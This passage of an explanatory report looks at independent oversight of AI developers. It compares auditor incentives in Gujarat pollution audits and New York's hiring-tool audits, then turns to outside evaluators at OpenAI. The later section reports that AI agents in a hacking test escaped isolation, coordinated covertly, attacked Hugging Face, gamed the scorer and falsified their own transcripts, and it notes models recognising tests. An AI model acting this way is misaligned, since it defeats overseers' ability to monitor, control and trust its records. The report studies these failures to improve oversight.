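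A professor who joins a company can bring new methods that have some benefits for safety, but then needs the company's permission to publish. Governments have begun to offer shared computing, through the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and Isambard-AI in Britain. This will help with some experiments, but it won't give researchers access to unreleased commercial models.

### Sceptical academics and confident insiders

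People inside and outside the companies also disagree about where AI is heading. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI might take over AI research and improve itself faster and faster. Seven of them worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, and nine were academics.

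Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed more about how it would happen. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that growth would be explosive.

One reading is that the academics are independent, because they don't have to impress investors, and that they remember decades of failed promises about AI. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence of rapid progress than it looks.

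The academics may instead be too far from the evidence. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. They discussed these scenarios regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement, whereas an academic who raised them risked looking like a crackpot. One professor said that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", which suggests that some of the doubt is habit and doesn't depend on the evidence.

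The four former employees are a useful check because they have seen a company from the inside and no longer depend on it for a salary. They had mixed views on how clear the path was, which hints that both readings are partly right. But four people can't settle much, and their knowledge goes out of date.

The pace of progress since the interviews supports the company staff's predictions. A workplace where agents do three days' work for every day of human work is much closer to what they expected than to what the sceptics expected. Progress has not become a self-sustaining explosion, though, so the academics could still be right on that point.

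The study's sample was also not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations. One person developed the codes for the analysis.

### Shared funders and friends

Many outside safety researchers work at charities rather than universities or companies. An article in Transformer argues that these form an insular community. Much of their money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. The largest such funder the article discusses is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Coefficient Giving supported the discovery of emergent misalignment. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

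Besides their financial ties, researchers at charities, funders and AI companies often live in the same few cities, share offices and friends, and move between one another's organisations. A founder and several researchers at METR, a charity that evaluates frontier models, came from frontier developers. Many of these researchers publish on their own forums instead of submitting their work to peer review.

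Ten charities may provide little more independent scrutiny than two if one funder's view of the important risks decides which projects get money. According to the publication Transformer, language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, keep rediscovering existing methods. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers hoping to find language were too quick to see it.

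The community has decent reasons for working this way. Peer review takes months, and by then the models have changed. It is also often poor in computer science, where overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT write their reviews. When most academics considered the subject fringe, researchers who worried about it had few other places to share their work.

Some dissent comes from inside the community too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *Safetywashing*, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". The charge of groupthink seems plausible for the choice of topics, but nobody has measured how strongly these groups' errors are correlated. Either way, it would be sensible to vary the funding more and to have work reviewed by people who don't already know its authors.

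### Productivity and freedom to criticise

A researcher who cares about safety might do more good by joining a company if insiders have better models, more computing power and more colleagues. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues this, noting that many kinds of safety research benefit greatly from direct access to frontier models and the infrastructure to work with them. Insiders also know which safeguards the company already uses and can sometimes install a better one themselves, while an outsider who invents the same safeguard has to persuade somebody to try it.

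Researchers outside AI companies are freer to criticise them, because a company controls its employees' pay, shares and permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account, but any company with a product to sell would be tempted to do the same. Governments and the public also find outsiders' criticism more credible. The methods outsiders develop can be useful to every developer, while a company may keep its methods private.

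Suppose a company researcher gets five times as much done as an outside researcher. If the company is willing to publish on a question, one more outside researcher adds a fifth as much to public knowledge as one more company researcher. But if the company's lawyers would block the paper, only the outside researcher adds anything.

This suggests that outsiders should concentrate on questions that companies would rather not answer in public, such as whether a chatbot encourages dependence or whether a popular benchmark is valid. Outsiders can test a benchmark with only API access and time, but to study dependence they need usage records that the company holds.

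## Paid auditors in Gujarat and New York City

Most professional auditors are paid by the organisation they audit, and AI developers offer to pay some of the groups that test their models. A client who dislikes an honest report can hire someone else next time. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised experiment to measure the effects of changing who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors. New York City required employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias, but left most decisions about the audits to the employers.

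### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits of highly polluting plants in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could close a plant, or cut off its water and electricity, for polluting too much or for not filing a report.

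*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) uses the price of these audits as evidence of their quality. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

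### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, picked at random, kept the usual system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to make four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
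3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

For the fourth change, the researchers compared the two readings of each pollutant:

d = (a − b) / s

Here a is the auditor's reading, b is the college's, and s is the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. A value of zero means the two readings matched. The researchers averaged these differences for each auditor. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

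Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors there. This shows how much auditors misreported under each system:

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
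| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit for some plants that were much cleaner than that, presumably because inventing a safe number was cheaper than measuring.

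The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms. It also didn't come from greater skill or better equipment, since the firms already had both.

### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the changed system. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30. This is better evidence of a safety outcome than any of the AI cases so far provides, because the comparison was randomised and the researchers measured the harmful substance directly.

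The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system also contributed a lot to the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give decent reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

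Pollution probably fell mostly at the dirtiest plants because they risked the harshest penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity. That share was under 10 percent for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the study. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect if the regulator had never punished anyone.

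About 30 percent of plants under each system filed no audit report, and the changes had no clear effect on this. Changing how auditors are paid can make them report more honestly, but it doesn't make a company file a report it doesn't want to file.

### Which change mattered

The Gujarat experiment shows that random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses worked as a package, but it included too few plants to test each one separately. It therefore does not prove that central payment alone makes auditors honest.

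Auditors under the new rules reported readings about 0.26 standard deviations higher at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonuses improved accuracy, but the bonuses weren't randomly assigned, so something else that changed that year could explain the increase. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the usual system became more accurate soon after a college rechecked one of their plants, even though the plant still chose and paid them.

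The parts probably also depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in customers even with some checking. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work has a reason to skip it, whoever pays.

The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

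### More inspections, little more compliance

The same economists ran a second experiment with the regulator at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. They doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The extra visits had to be random, so inspectors couldn't choose which plants in the group received them. Compliance rose only slightly.

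The economists' explanation is that random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than visits the regulator chose itself. Normally, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the economists' simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on their model of how the regulator and the plants behave, but the small effect of doubling inspections comes directly from the experiment.

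More scrutiny doesn't always help. Doubling the number of visits did little because most went to plants with little to find. Assigning auditors at random may have helped by stopping plants from choosing lenient ones, though the first experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other reforms in the package. Together, the two experiments make it reasonable to stop companies from choosing their own auditors, while letting someone who knows the industry decide where to look hardest. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so with better information it could have targeted its inspections better still.

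### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It took effect in July 2023 and applies to software that scores or sorts job applicants or employees up for promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), says that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, they have published a summary of the audit, and they have given the required notices.

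The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. For each group g, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio of g = selection rate of g / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 men (30 percent) and 33 women (22 percent). The ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could keep using the tool as long as it published the result.

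The auditor has to be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer hires the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Access is difficult because most employers rent these tools from software companies, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can examine how the tool works or what data the vendor trained it on.

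### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job applicant might. They spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and job listings. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice telling applicants about the tool. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

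The study doesn't show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers used identical software, one ranking applicants purely by its score and the other treating the score as one of several equal factors, only the first would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the score. An employer might also not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find.

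Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that have complied but not those that have failed to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply, had stopped using them for jobs in New York. This is an effect of the law, but it's unclear whether it helped applicants, because the people who replaced the software may have been more or less biased than it was.

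There are also signs that employers withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This evidence doesn't show how many audits are missing, but it is consistent with employers being able to choose which results to publish.

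The fines give employers little reason to publish an unfavourable audit. The highest penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1 percent chance of paying the full amount (an invented figure), the expected cost of withholding the audit is about $5,500. In 2023 a company paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over hiring software that rejected older applicants. If publishing an unfavourable audit raised the chance of a settlement that size by more than 1.5 percentage points, the expected cost of publishing would be higher than that of withholding.

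The number of audits later grew only slightly. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 116, covering about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool improved. Many applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that tools that seemed to pass the 0.8 test could often fail it once these applicants are taken into account.

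### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Enforcement relied on complaints, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the state's reviewers called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible.

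The department had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers on complying with this law, so it has a reason to stress the risk of tougher enforcement, but the figures come from the Comptroller.

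As in the repeat checks in Gujarat, a second reviewer in New York examined the same material as the first and found far more wrong with it. But that reviewer looked only at audits that employers had chosen to publish, and only after two years of weak enforcement. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking for demonstrations of the tools.

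Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. It led to some audits and made at least one employer stop using its tools in the city. But most of the steps between an audit and a fairer decision are optional. The employer decides whether the law applies and doesn't have to change anything after a bad result, and an applicant who finds the audit has to work out what an impact ratio means.

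### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of frontier developers. Independent experts would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and would judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also cover systems a company uses only internally.

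The proposal defines four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- The first corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all frontier developers.
- The second requires more confidential information and looks at risk across the whole company. It is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

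New York's law has no comparable scale. A reader of a published bias audit can't easily tell how much of the information the auditor verified and how much the auditor accepted unchecked from the employer or vendor.

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to improve auditors' incentives. The company would apparently still choose its auditor, but under standard terms meant to stop it from shopping around for a lenient one. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. The proposal also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they audit. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

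That last body is modeled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since a 2002 law. Those companies still hire their own auditors, as Duflo and colleagues note, and in 2013 the economists knew of no audit market where the audited party didn't hire the auditor. So the proposal includes something like Gujarat's repeat checks, but not its random assignment, and it leaves central payment as a possibility. An overseer that can end an auditor's career may be enough, but it would have to look for bad audits as well as have the authority to punish them. Gujarat's regulator could already withdraw certificates, and false reports were common anyway.

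Some of the proposal's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate or certify products, which could gain business from it. That is a reason to settle the rules on independence before the market grows.

### Audit duties in Illinois and Europe

Illinois will be the first American state to require such audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law also required an independent auditor, but employers still chose and paid the auditor and, in practice, decided whether anyone saw the result. The Illinois requirement will likewise do little to ensure independence if developers can choose among competing auditors, pay them directly and expect nobody to repeat any of the work.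 It should at least be easier to enforce than New York's, because it applies every year to a few large companies and everyone will know which of them ought to have filed a report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on outside evaluators instead of a yearly audit. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as running their own tests. The developer appoints the evaluators, and the code creates no central fund to pay them. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already assessed and at least as safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

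But the developer must explain to the EU's AI Office why it chose its evaluators, or why it used none, and pass on any reports they wrote. This requirement deals with part of New York's problem, because the AI Office can challenge the explanation for a missing evaluation. It does less about lenient evaluators, unless the AI Office repeats some of their tests.

### Where the comparison with pollution fails

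Gujarat's repeat checks were possible because everyone agreed on what to measure. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer with the same equipment could return ten days later and get a comparable number. The risk from a frontier model has no such agreed measure. Two competent evaluators can test the same model and honestly disagree about whether it could help someone build a weapon, or whether it would behave differently if it found no signs of being monitored.

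Accuracy bonuses could therefore backfire in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, agreement with the repeat reading was good evidence of accuracy, but two AI evaluators might agree only because both missed the same problem. If an evaluator earned more for agreeing with a second one, the safest strategy would be to run the same standard tests and draw the same conclusions. The two would then miss more of the same problems, and the second evaluator would add little.

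Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could do roughly the same job. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, and they specialise in different dangers. An auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for several years at a time may be better in complex fields such as financial auditing, and this seems sensible for AI too.

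There are also too few frontier developers for a convincing randomised trial. Chance differences between the two groups mostly cancelled out across Gujarat's 473 plants, but they would not across six or eight companies. The worst harms that the audits are supposed to prevent may be so rare that a company with poor safeguards goes years without one. Even a good audit system might therefore never produce evidence as clear as Gujarat's.

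However, parts of an AI audit are much more like measuring smoke. A second evaluator can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, whether a promised safeguard is switched on, or how often a model answers a fixed set of dangerous requests. For these claims, a regulator could choose the auditor, pay from a common fund and have someone repeat a random fifth of the work. An auditor who knew the work might be repeated might be more careful with the rest of the report too, but the Gujarat experiment can't show whether honesty about measurable claims would carry over to the others.

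## Outside evaluators at OpenAI in 2026

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would require developers to show outsiders confidential information. OpenAI did this in 2026. In the summer it let three outside researchers study a break-in by its AI agents, and in November it announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would assess its models from inside the company.

### The July break-in

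In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to get hidden data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended each to work alone and offline.

The agents got round both restrictions. They left one another messages in an internal system for downloading software, reached the internet through the same system, and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release did most of this. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

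Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, ending the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's security team began the investigation that uncovered the attack on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity, and connected the attack to Hugging Face the next day.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a charity that evaluates frontier models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

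The team had planned a two-day visit. OpenAI gave it about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's staff had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team asked how they had built the set and pointed out gaps in its draft reports. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimates that the agents in them produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the main message board during the incident.

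OpenAI also provided over 70,000 messages and files from that board, and nine of its researchers answered questions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis. The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for any further data. It also couldn't experiment on the research model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

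OpenAI set the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did, why they did it, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI requested the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. These questions matter more for preventing another incident than the ones METR examined.

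### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them quickly took part.

Many of the agents had been working on impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of its target programs, nobody could reach the flag through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

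The agents could have submitted the flag and received a perfect score. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

METR concludes that the attack grew out of this effort, and that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer rather than for the answers. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30 percent as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

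Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. For example, an agent with little of its computing budget left might agree to crash its own target program so that the rest could learn what happened next. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or possibly unethical, but only a few refused to take part.

Agents tried to falsify their own transcripts, which should concern people who monitor AI more than any of the other findings. They developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran a different one. METR found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined. All the cases were small tests, and an agent had to take visible steps to set up the trick. In the reasoning METR examined, the deception was aimed at the scorer rather than at people. But people investigating an incident rely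 on the same transcripts, so a more thorough version of the trick could mislead them too.

### How far to trust the investigation

Most of the transcripts were so long that the team had to leave the bulk of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The analysis contained errors that the team didn't catch for some time.

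In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies, but it isn't confident that it would have detected them. This is a serious weakness, although three people could have read very little of the material in six days without help.

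A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. It also couldn't rule out that agents had altered records without leaving a trace, especially after 13 July, when they gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 verbatim quotations, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

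METR knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It admits that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Unlike in Gujarat, no fee was at stake, but an evaluator that needs to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

### What METR added to OpenAI's account

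It isn't possible to separate the two accounts completely. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that METR and Redwood's work informed its own analysis.

The two accounts differ mainly on the agents' motive. In its summary, OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but adds that beliefs about the grader kept many agents going. METR's evidence suggests that the agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet won't stop an agent that is trying to find out how people check its work.

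METR also counted the agents and described the falsified transcripts, which OpenAI's summary did not do. Anyone who read only that summary would have learned that the agents cheated and worked together, but not that some had started to tamper with the evidence.

OpenAI could examine things that METR couldn't. It found that unauthorised messages between agents, and attempts to probe its computer systems, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also reported that its system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been applied to these tests. These claims are plausible, but checking them was outside METR's remit. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

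### Why tests of a finished model would have missed it

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists many such tests for scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its entry for GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 9 July, the day after the agents set up their main message board. Apollo had found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

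That verdict may well have been correct. But about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. OpenAI never planned to release that model, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

Apollo Research uses the incident to argue that outsiders need to work inside developers, and gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
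- The danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo's examples include whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.
- Models may recognise that they are in a test, in which case good behaviour proves little.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, more than a year before the attack, that companies will deploy the most advanced systems internally first.

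Apollo Research's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September illustrates the problem of models recognising tests. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for Sol. But Astra also wrote in 41 to 51 percent of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with it. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

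Apollo is right that a test of the finished Sol could not have revealed the July attack. It is less clear that an embedded evaluator would have prevented it, because OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs. According to the company's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board around late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using another improvised board during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test need not be stopped.

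So people at OpenAI had some of the relevant information but didn't understand how serious it was. An outsider looking only for misbehaviour might have reacted more strongly, or might have been studying a different training run at the time. Asking which tests OpenAI's monitoring covered would have been more reliable, because it could have exposed the gap even if the evaluator had never come across the message board.

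### The September pledges

In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

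Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum publishes standards for outside evaluations. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini, who led the face analysis audits, and Owain Evans, who supervised the work on emergent misalignment. They set out five conditions:

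1. Independence: evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. A developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and never makes a reward depend on their findings.
2. Variety: each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Transparency: evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or intellectual property.
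4. Protection: the company does not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators can count on their funding even if they produce them.
5. Access: evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do similar work, and can talk to staff candidly in private. The exception is sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The fourth condition would at least partly ease the pressure that METR described, but protecting an evaluator's funding doesn't guarantee that the company will invite the evaluator back.

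A few days after the letter, OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors. These included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

### The November pilot

OpenAI announced the first four embedded assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different job:

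- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.
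- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitoring may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also plan a separate assessment of the monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
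- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of the company's own researchers.

The terms differ between organisations. The table compares the requests in the letter with terms that Transluce made public in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and that Apollo made public in statements Mowshowitz quotes.

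| | What the letter asked for | Terms of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems, serious incidents and the company's own practices | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Duration | No set period | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Transluce: selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
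| Staff interviews | Candid, private conversations | Apollo: can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redaction | Temporary, and for a few specific reasons | Transluce: OpenAI can request it for any non-public information. Apollo: OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
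| Publication | Findings and evidence, under the evaluator's control | Transluce: controls its report, but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Pay | No reward that depends on findings, and secure funding | Transluce: no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

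The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term. Under the same rule, METR could not have published most of its August report, because an internal-only model drove the attack. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with power over the company will see them, but the public won't be able to check what the committee does in response.

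The rule on staff interviews could also hide important findings. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a request to stop a training run. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence, such as an email. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company a lot of control over facts that exist only in employees' memories.

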